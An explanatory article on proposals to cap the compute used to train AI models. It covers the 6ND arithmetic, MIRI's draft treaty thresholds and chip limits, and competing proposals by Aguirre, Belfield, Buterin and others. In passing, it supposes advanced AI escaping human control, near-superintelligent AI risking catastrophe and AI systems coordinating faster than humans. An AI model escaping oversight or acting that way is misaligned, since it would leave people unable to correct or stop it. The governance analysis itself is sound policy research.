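# Compute caps on AI chips: can hardware limits hold down the size of AI models?

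## What would a compute cap limit?

A compute cap is a limit on the computing power, or compute, that can be used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A legislature could set the limit in law, engineers could build it into chips, or states could get a similar effect by limiting how many AI chips factories make. Interest in the idea comes from how AI has grown. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the increase in compute behind leading AI systems at 350 million-fold over thirteen years, and notes that the most notable systems tend to be those that used the most compute.

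Some researchers want to stop that growth because they expect much more capable AI to escape human control. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs and banning some kinds of AI research.

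### What training costs

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions that use adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. During training, software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow and calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the error. It then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After training on trillions of tokens, the developer freezes the parameters. Running the finished model is called inference, which uses the same arithmetic to make predictions but doesn't update the parameters.

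Most of this work happens on AI chips, processors that perform many multiplications at once. A common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can do about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) at 16-bit precision. FLOP/s measures speed, while FLOP counts all the arithmetic steps in a computation. Legal ceilings on training usually limit FLOP.

A short rule gives the count for a training run:

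C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a code-writing model, derives the factor of six. Each parameter takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, as a token passes forward through the model. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the inputs to each layer. Kaplan and colleagues had already used 6N per token in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). This figure leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage.

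Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model provides a check on the rule. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. Including the arithmetic the rule omits would add about 4 per cent at the passage length Meta used for most of the training.

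A cap on training would not limit inference, which takes far less compute per token because it needs only the forward pass. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the standard estimate of about two operations per parameter for each token. For Llama 405B, that comes to 810 billion operations per token. The model would have to process about 47 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. A popular model's users can together exceed that total, but each of them needs only a tiny fraction of the training compute.

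### Why training takes thousands of chips

A run's compute also equals the number of chips, times the average speed of each chip, times the number of seconds they run. Meta's H100 chips averaged about 400 trillion FLOP/s, well under their peak, because they spent part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to train Llama 405B. Meta used up to 16,384 of them, and that many would need 67 days.

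Memory is the other reason. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the chip. At two bytes each, the model's 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten chips can hold, and training needs additional memory for gradients.

Developers therefore have to divide the work, which they do in two main ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on its own share of the text. The groups then combine their gradients so that all the copies make the same adjustment and stay identical. This exchange involves a lot of data, because a full set of gradients has as many numbers as the model has parameters, and Meta's groups had to synchronise about every 16 million tokens.

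In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds only some of the model's layers, so no group needs room for the whole model. The first group processes a batch of text and sends its intermediate results to the second, which handles the next layers, and so on. Corrections then travel back through the groups in reverse order. A slow link anywhere delays the groups behind it.

Meta combined the two. For the main phase of training, it split its 16,384 chips into 128 groups of 128, each working on different text. Within a group, it divided the layers into 16 stages and had eight chips share each stage's arithmetic. Those eight exchange data most intensively, so Meta kept them inside one server. The exchange of gradients between groups can run over slower connections, which matters a lot for any cap that works by slowing the links between chips.

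### What a FLOP ceiling means for size

Under the rule C ≈ 6ND, a cap on C limits the product of N and D, so the largest possible N depends on how much text the developer uses per parameter. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes to study that choice. They found that the best use of a growing compute budget is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

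With D = 20N, the formula becomes C ≈ 120N². A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP then allows a model of roughly 91 billion parameters, and a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP allows roughly 9 billion. Because compute grows with the square of model size, a hundredfold cut in compute shrinks the model only tenfold. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. Meta's fit to its own data put the best ratio at about 41 at the scale of Llama 405B, and at that ratio 10^24 FLOP would train a model of about 64 billion parameters.

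Nothing obliges a developer to follow either ratio. The table applies 6ND to six published models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Under 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | yes |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | yes |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | no |
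| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | no |

A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, but prohibit Qwen3-8B, which is a thirty-fifth of the size but was trained on far more tokens. Developers train small models for so long because they are cheaper to run than large ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that inference cost depends on a model's size and not on the number of tokens it was trained on.

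A larger model trained on less text does fit under the ceiling, then, but it wastes part of the budget. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test this. They gave it about the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. The equation they fitted to their experiments shows where the loss comes from:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

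L is the model's average prediction error, and 1.69 is a floor set by the unpredictability of language. The formula gives 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Gopher's extra parameters reduce the middle term slightly, but its shortage of training text raises the last term by more.

The word "active" in the table marks a bigger gap between compute and size. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel sub-networks, and a small router picks a few of them to do the arithmetic for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) therefore follows the usual convention of putting only active parameters into 6ND. By that count, Trinity Large, which the American company Arcee AI describes in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), is about the size of Llama 405B but used a twenty-ninth of the compute. The flagship in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is four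 times Llama's size and used a quarter of the compute. Researchers also apply the 20-to-1 ratio to active parameters, as in the experiments in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026). A developer who did so with Trinity's ratio of active to total parameters could train a model with about 2.8 trillion parameters under 10^24 FLOP. All of those parameters would still have to sit in memory, so the model would need many chips even though it needed few operations.

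So a FLOP ceiling is a poor way to limit model size, but its advocates have a different goal. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training. Operations serve as a proxy because an inspector can count them in advance. The proxy fails for some specialised systems. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

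### Five things a cap can fix

Proposals differ in which quantity they hold down:

- The power of one chip. The export controls that the Biden administration placed on the most powerful AI chips have this form. A buyer can compensate by linking more of the weaker chips.
- The number of chips that can work together. Chips would exchange data at full speed within a small authorised group and only slowly with anything outside it. Someone with ten thousand of them would own many small computers and no large one.
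- The operations in one training run. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is a legal one, so somebody has to check what the chips are doing.
- The chips one owner may hold unmonitored. In MIRI's draft the line is the capacity of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The drafters reason that an illegally large run on so few chips would be infeasibly slow.
- The chips made each year. This is a production quota. It bounds the compute available to everybody without deciding who gets it.

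Only the ceiling on operations limits the product of chips, speed and time. The others limit hardware but not training time, so with half as many chips, Meta could have trained the same model in 134 days. How well a hardware limit works therefore depends on how long a developer will wait and whether the limit is tight enough to stretch training from months to decades. The ceiling on operations does not by itself stop anyone from exceeding it, which is why MIRI's draft pairs it with a limit on unmonitored chips.

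The phrase "compute cap" has two established uses, which correspond to different items in this list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses it for physical limits on chip-to-chip networking. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a press summary of that paper, explains the term as built-in limits on how many chips each AI chip can connect with. In discussions of treaties, it usually means a legal ceiling on the FLOP in a training run. A networking limit is built into the chip, so it applies regardless of who owns the chip or what the local law says. It does not limit total computation, however, because a small authorised group of chips could run for years without exceeding it.

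### Why chips are the usual target

An AI model is made from data, algorithms and compute, and a government could in principle ration any of them. But data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy without limit. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on the use of AI are not enough on their own, because a copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware and a regulator would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft or a public release. Training a frontier model is harder to hide. The chips in Meta's run could draw 700 watts each, or about 11 megawatts in total before cooling.

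Chips are also physical goods, so a seller can refuse to hand them over and an inspector can count them, and few firms can make them. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC in turn depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, and they took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a state could not quickly develop its own supply. Sastry and colleagues add that chips would become harder to govern if the market became less concentrated.

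## What cap has MIRI proposed, and why those numbers?

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in *TIME* magazine that governments should shut down large clusters of AI chips and cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He did not give a number for the cap, but he wanted it lowered over the following years because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same compute.

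In MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues propose a legal ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on any training run. To support it, they would allow no more than 16 H100s to be kept together outside monitored sites. Unlike Yudkowsky's, their ceiling doesn't fall on a schedule. They hope to keep it effective by banning research into better algorithms, and a technical body could lower it if such research continued despite the ban.

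### The rules on training

| Compute used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, approval in advance and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a finished model | Banned |

The draft treats any process that adjusts a model's parameters as a training run, including the fine-tuning that developers do after a model's first long run on text. Every operation counts at least once toward the cap, even when chips use shorter, less precise numbers to work faster. A developer therefore can't fit more training under the cap by counting an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one.

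A developer who wants to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, has to give the technical body the training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the FLOP needed. Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Once training has started, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. Training above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

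The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, or post-training, addresses models that people already have. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. Because nobody could recall all those copies, the draft lets people keep using old models and is meant only to prevent large modifications. It does this by counting all training on a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

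### The rules on chips

Inspectors can't approve or stop a run in a building they don't know about, so the draft also regulates where chips are. These rules apply to covered chip clusters, defined as any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, as would a single GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia system that fills one rack.

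Each state would have 120 days from the agreement's start to find every such cluster on its territory, bring it into a declared site and hand over a register of the chips. After that, it would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction.

Consolidation would affect large companies less than the word suggests, because a big data centre could keep its site and its owner as long as it admitted inspectors. The owner of a small cluster might have to send the chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Sets of up to 16 H100s could remain unmonitored, provided that nobody combined them into a larger cluster or moved them to avoid monitoring. The draft also allows annual limits on chip production, so that no state can stockpile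 chips and then withdraw.

### How 16 chips relate to 10^24 operations

Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. With 8-bit numbers an H100's peak speed is about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, twice its 16-bit speed. They assume 8-bit training at 50 per cent of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then deliver

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

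At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP takes a hundred times as long, or two years. Meta's H100s averaged a lower speed per chip when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At that speed, 16 chips would need 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

So the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could pass the reporting threshold in a week or two, and the drafters accept that. They rely on the banned run taking two years, which they think is too long for most people to attempt. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion to the draft, adds that a run of unprecedented length might not stay secret. The cap does less to prevent banned post-training, because by the same arithmetic someone with 16 legal chips could reach that limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

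Larger hidden clusters are a bigger problem. The table below extends the calculation to them, assuming they also run at half of peak speed, and shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each size would be to find.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | quite difficult below this size |
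| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | easy |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could finish a banned run in less than two weeks, and the drafters don't know whether anyone would find it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divided enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips in declared sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They concluded that as the limit on compute falls, the first two remain workable but finding hidden chips becomes intractable. MIRI concedes that the 16-chip threshold "probably isn't reliably monitorable", but it gave that drawback little weight because a threshold that inspectors could confidently enforce would make much larger runs possible.

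The drafters considered a phased start, with ten days to declare clusters above 100,000 chips, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller ones. This would match the pace at which intelligence services can search, but it would also give states that wanted to cheat more time to hide their smaller clusters.

### Why the ceiling is so low

MIRI's main reason is that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling equation predicts a model's average error from its size and the amount of text it is trained on, but not what the model will be able to do. At 20 tokens per parameter, the equation gives an error of about 1.92 for a run of 10^24 FLOP and 1.78 for a run 500 times as large. A regulator could not tell from either figure whether the model could design a weapon or carry out AI research. As MIRI points out, such equations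 also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both are improving fast.

That improvement is the second reason for a low number. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to about a third each year. MIRI expected an agreement to take effect one or two years after the draft. On that estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model as good as one that took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI wrote the draft. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis MIRI published in December 2025, suggests the pace may be much faster.

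The ceiling was below the training compute of leading models from the start. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short version of the agreement from May 2026, GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and about 30 had passed that level by 2025. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. Unofficial estimates for the biggest models of 2026 reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

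MIRI proposed banning training runs far smaller than those behind the frontier models of 2025, even though it did not think those models were dangerous in the sense that concerned it. It defends this by comparing the consequences of the two possible mistakes. A cap that is too low deprives the world of useful systems, which MIRI admits could be a huge loss, but one that is too high could end in human extinction. MIRI compares the situation to that of a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake.

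This argument supports a low ceiling, but not 10^24 in particular. Someone who accepted it could just as well choose 10^23, and someone who thought extinction unlikely, or put more value on what better models could do for medicine, might choose 10^26. MIRI calls its thresholds a best guess and describes the bet behind each. With the upper threshold, it is betting that nobody can build superintelligence using 10^24 FLOP and the methods that exist when the agreement begins. With the lower one, it is betting that nobody can do so using 10^22 FLOP and whatever methods researchers discover illegally afterwards.

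The lower threshold is also meant to leave hobbyists alone. MIRI estimates that a run at the ceiling would cost around a million dollars, so a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost roughly $10,000, more than most people would spend by accident. Models of that size had so far appeared harmless to Scher and colleagues. The technical body could also learn what current methods can achieve from runs between the thresholds, which would help it decide whether to move the limits. In an emergency, its director could lower them immediately for up to 30 days, but the agreement's governing council would have to approve keeping them lower for longer.

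Arms control treaties have set numerical limits before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what the signatories already had, forcing them to scrap dozens of warships. Scher and colleagues like numbers in treaties because they leave less to argue about than words do. FLOP is a looser measure than tonnage, though, because better algorithms get three times as much out of the same amount of compute each year.

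### Eight chips, sixteen or sixty-four

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, gives a stricter figure. One of its replies to readers' objections, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, suggests making it illegal for a person to own more than "(say) eight" unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000. The reply doesn't derive the number. It argues that the world shouldn't try to find out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky, because a limit that is too low only hampers a few people's projects.

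An earlier version of MIRI's agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is also on the site and already sets the limit at 16 chips. A note explains that this is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, but is probably still safe for some time. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take four years on eight chips, compared with two years on 16. The November draft lists eight as a limit that the technical body might adopt later.

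MIRI compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. It estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so reaching the threshold would take 48 to 160 consumer PCs. Few hobbyists have that many, but some universities exceed the threshold and would have to declare their clusters.

Some readers of the proposal think a cap of 16 chips is far too low. One worked out that 16 H100s, running at half their 16-bit speed, would need about 1,981 years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reader argued that since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, a limit of about 64 chips would be safe enough. Even if algorithms became ten times as efficient, 64 chips would take around 50 years to produce a model as good as the frontier models of the time.

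MIRI replies that the reader should have measured against a training run of 10^24 FLOP, where the agreement is supposed to stop training, rather than one of 5 × 10^26. That 500-fold difference accounts for most of the disagreement. MIRI also prefers to calculate with 8-bit numbers, which cuts the time for the larger run from 1,981 years to about 990. With 64 chips, an owner could pass MIRI's 10^24 limit in six months.

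The answer holds only for someone who already accepts the ceiling. The underlying dispute is about how much algorithms will improve during a halt. If they improve tenfold in total, as the reader assumed, 16 chips would still need about a century to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If they keep improving threefold a year, the 500-fold gap would close in less than six years. After that, two years on 16 chips would be enough, provided the model fitted into their 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The case for 16 chips depends heavily on how well the agreement's research ban would work, and a lower chip limit would add little delay if the ban failed. Halving the limit to eight chips would double the length of a run, but threefold annual progress would cancel that in under eight months.

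The thresholds have changed less than the rules around them. The version on the book's website has the same training limits, but it counts a run as approved if the supervising agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The November draft instead requires written consent from American and Chinese inspectors, and it adds the list of approved methods. MIRI's May 2026 summary repeats all the thresholds, and Scher and colleagues published the agreement in conference proceedings that July. A 2026 proposal to amend the definition of a cluster concerns memory and responds to the possibility of training one model across many small sites.

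### A limit that inspectors enforce

MIRI's proposed cap would be a legal limit, which a state would enforce by tracking where chips are and monitoring their use. The proposal doesn't require chips that block large training runs themselves. Scher and colleagues would prefer chips that could report on their own use, but they judge that current chips aren't secure enough. An owner could exploit weaknesses in the monitoring software or never install it. Until a better method exists, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips, and any chips they couldn't check would have to stay switched off.

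Inspectors would first establish whether a cluster is training a new model or running an old one. The draft permits most use of old models, which makes the inspectors' work much easier. That permission rests on a judgement from August 2025 that the models available then could do little by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can automate a large part of AI research, controls on training are no longer enough, and inspectors would also have to examine what models are doing. Models have become much more capable since they wrote that.

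Because the chips would still work, a government could openly break the agreement quickly. A declared site with 100,000 H100s could pass the ceiling in an afternoon. A state would have to give 12 months' notice to leave, and the other members could respond to a violation with sanctions or, as a last resort, a cyber or military attack on the site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they wanted to preserve the use of existing AI and think strong verification and a willingness to act would be enough.

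Scher and colleagues expect hardware to eventually take over some of the inspectors' work. They cite an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Replacing today's chips with secure ones might take another four years. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead retrofit existing chips in one or two years, if governments had already located them.

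## Who else has proposed caps, and how do their versions differ?

The policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP before MIRI did. It was part of their draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which they published in November 2023 in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Other writers have since suggested a ceiling a thousand times higher, a ban on selling chips to countries that don't supervise their developers, and a switch that could turn off most of the world's AI chips in an emergency.

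### Ceilings on training

Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty would have states regulate AI systems trained with more than 10^21 FLOP, enough to train a model of about 3 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and ban those trained with more than 10^24. The ban is wider than MIRI's because it covers owning and using a system as well as training it, so it would have outlawed GPT-4.

The treaty is much less detailed than MIRI's agreement. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation but doesn't explain how to count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that developers use for training. States would report their "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the draft doesn't define, and would negotiate later over an international agency to check them. The treaty also bans human-level AI however little compute it takes, but gives no test for recognising it.

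Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, proposes two caps in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would limit the total compute behind a model to 10^27 FLOP, to stop AI from becoming too powerful, and the speed at which an AI system runs to 10^20 FLOP/s, to stop it from operating too quickly. With a cap on training alone, a developer could still run a permitted model on as many chips as it could buy. Aguirre warns that advanced systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups more effective than any human organisation, so his speed limit applies to a whole system of connected models.

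The speed limit he suggests is loose. It equals the combined speed of about 100,000 H100s running at their full 16-bit rate. A system that fast could run Llama 3.1 405B at roughly 120 million tokens per second, enough for 12 million copies producing ten tokens a second each.

Aguirre counts training compute more broadly than the 6ND rule does, including the compute used to prepare data and for any later fine-tuning. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the compute that went into the large one, so the developer couldn't use this method to get under the cap.

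When Aguirre published his essay in March 2025, his ceiling was above every known training run. Unofficial estimates for the largest models of 2026 are slightly above it. In *How to not build AGI*, the chapter that sets out the plan, he concedes that a compute limit probably won't prevent dangerous human-level AI unless it is quite low. He wants the cap to stop a runaway to superintelligence, and would manage less extreme systems through licensing and by making developers liable for harm. MIRI is also trying to prevent superintelligence, so the thousandfold gap between the two ceilings is partly a disagreement about how much compute superintelligence would need. Aguirre says a larger or smaller number might prove justified.

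The two plans also start differently. Under Aguirre's, the United States would act first. It would ask companies to halt any run that might exceed the ceiling and urge other countries to do the same. If those countries refused, it could lift the pause. American regulators would then register runs above 10^25 FLOP and require chipmakers to build in controls. The United States, China and other chipmaking countries would set up an international agency only after that. Aguirre expects enforcement to be manageable because so few companies make the hardware.

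### Controlling chips instead

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, proposes restricting chip exports rather than capping training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that an international AI agency had certified as supervising their developers properly.

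Belfield would build the agreement on existing US export controls. Members would start with a register of advanced chips, and reports from six companies would be enough at first. They would then record who was responsible for each chip and carry out random audits, and later require chips with built-in security features. They would withhold chips from countries outside the system only in the last phase. He thinks this threat would work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile is a poor substitute for continued access.

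Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, divide the world into countries that are allowed the technology and those that are not, and probably antagonise China. His main reply is that export controls already do these things, whereas his agreement would give an excluded country a way back in. But it would do little to hold down the size of models in certified countries. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies pool their largest training runs in a joint project, and he thought a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which is 200,000 times MIRI's ceiling, was possible by 2030.

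Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would not limit compute in normal times. In *d/acc* (2025), an essay on defensive technology, he describes a reserve power to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He would support this power only if he became convinced that legal liability for harm was not enough.

Under the scheme Buterin describes, every new industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that needed new digital signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any of the three refused to sign, the chips would stop. Laptops and other consumer hardware would be unaffected. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't shut down some owners' chips while leaving others running. Buterin likes this feature because governments tend to exempt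 their own armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster. The drawback is that a shutdown would stop useful work along with dangerous work.

The switch would stop inference as well as training, so it avoids a weakness that Buterin sees in rules based on training cost. He points out that DeepSeek trained V3 for only about $6 million, and that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 shift more of the cost to inference.

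*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these tools in a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a compute threshold. The paper mentions 10^25 FLOP as a possible starting point but would leave the number to an expert panel, which could lower it when a new model matched earlier models' test results with less compute.

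The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues combines hardware controls that would block oversized runs, a system that would track chips and their users, and laws that would restrict production and exports. They think the whole system could collapse if any one part were missing. For each part they ask who sets the rules, what prevents violations and how anyone would check, much as a tax system needs a tax code, deductions from wages and audits. They admit the hardware is the least ready part. The designs that best resist tampering need years of research, while a version manufacturers could introduce within a year would be easier to defeat.

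*Building the Pause Button*, a web page by the campaign group PauseAI, whose volunteers worked on the idea, lists steps governments could take to prepare, including finding out where AI chips are now and creating a body to license their use. Unlike Aguirre, PauseAI doesn't expect any country to pause on its own, because that country would bear the economic cost while everyone shared the benefit.

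### How long a cap should last

The proposals differ as much in duration as in level.

| Proposal | What it limits | Level | Who enforces it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Compute in a training run | 10^24 FLOP | International inspectors and member states | No fixed end |
| Miotti and Wasil | Compute behind any AI system, new or existing | 10^24 FLOP | Each state, later an international agency | Until the agency can build superintelligence safely |
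| Aguirre | Total compute behind a model, and running speed | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | US regulators and chipmakers, later an international agency | Until there are strong safety guarantees |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Compute in a training run | 10^25 FLOP as an example | Hardware, national regulators and an international body | Temporary, with no stated condition for ending |
| Belfield | Exports of advanced chips | No FLOP ceiling | Chip-exporting states | Until the importing country complies |
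| Buterin | All industrial AI computing | Cut of 90 to 99 per cent | Chips that need signatures from three bodies | One or two years, in an emergency |

None of these authors proposes a permanent ceiling, but some of their conditions for lifting it would be very hard to meet. Miotti and Wasil's agency would need "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy superintelligence. Aguirre suggests provable guarantees of safety as the standard for raising his limit. If nobody can meet these conditions, the ceilings would stay in place indefinitely.

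Another question is who would be allowed to gather the evidence. Miotti had earlier co-written a proposal for a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI, and the treaty's agency would study highly powerful systems. One reader, commenting on the *international treaty for global compute caps* when it appeared online, argued against exempting any such consortium from the cap. The reader wrote that a dangerous larger run is dangerous whoever carries it out, and that countries will want to do any safe one for their own projects.

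Better algorithms would weaken any long-lasting ceiling, as they would MIRI's. Aguirre cites progress in image recognition at close to the threefold annual rate that MIRI uses, and says a compute limit would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as fast. Faster chips add to the problem, because the rules would then cover smaller and smaller clusters and eventually single chips.

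Better algorithms do less to undermine a short emergency cut. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would take about two years to cancel out a 90 per cent cut in compute and about four years to cancel out a 99 per cent cut. Buterin argues that a year or two of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. He still calls the switch a stopgap, because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

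Buterin's plan also requires somebody to recognise the emergency. He imagines an AI close to superintelligence starting to do things that risk catastrophe, after which the three bodies would stop signing. MIRI, in its comparison with a driver in fog, assumes that such a warning may not come in time. People who expect clear warnings have good reason to prefer the reserve power, since it places little burden on developers until it is used, while those who don't will want a ceiling already in force despite the burden.

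### The law in December 2026

No government is known to have capped training compute. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but developers who cross it only take on extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP.

The reported results of the US-China talks in autumn 2026 contain no limit on compute either. In September, President Trump rejected an AI industry proposal to slow frontier development, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The executive behind the proposal conceded that a verifiable US-China limit might be unachievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). When President Xi visited the White House later that month, he called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *'Under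 human control'*). They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

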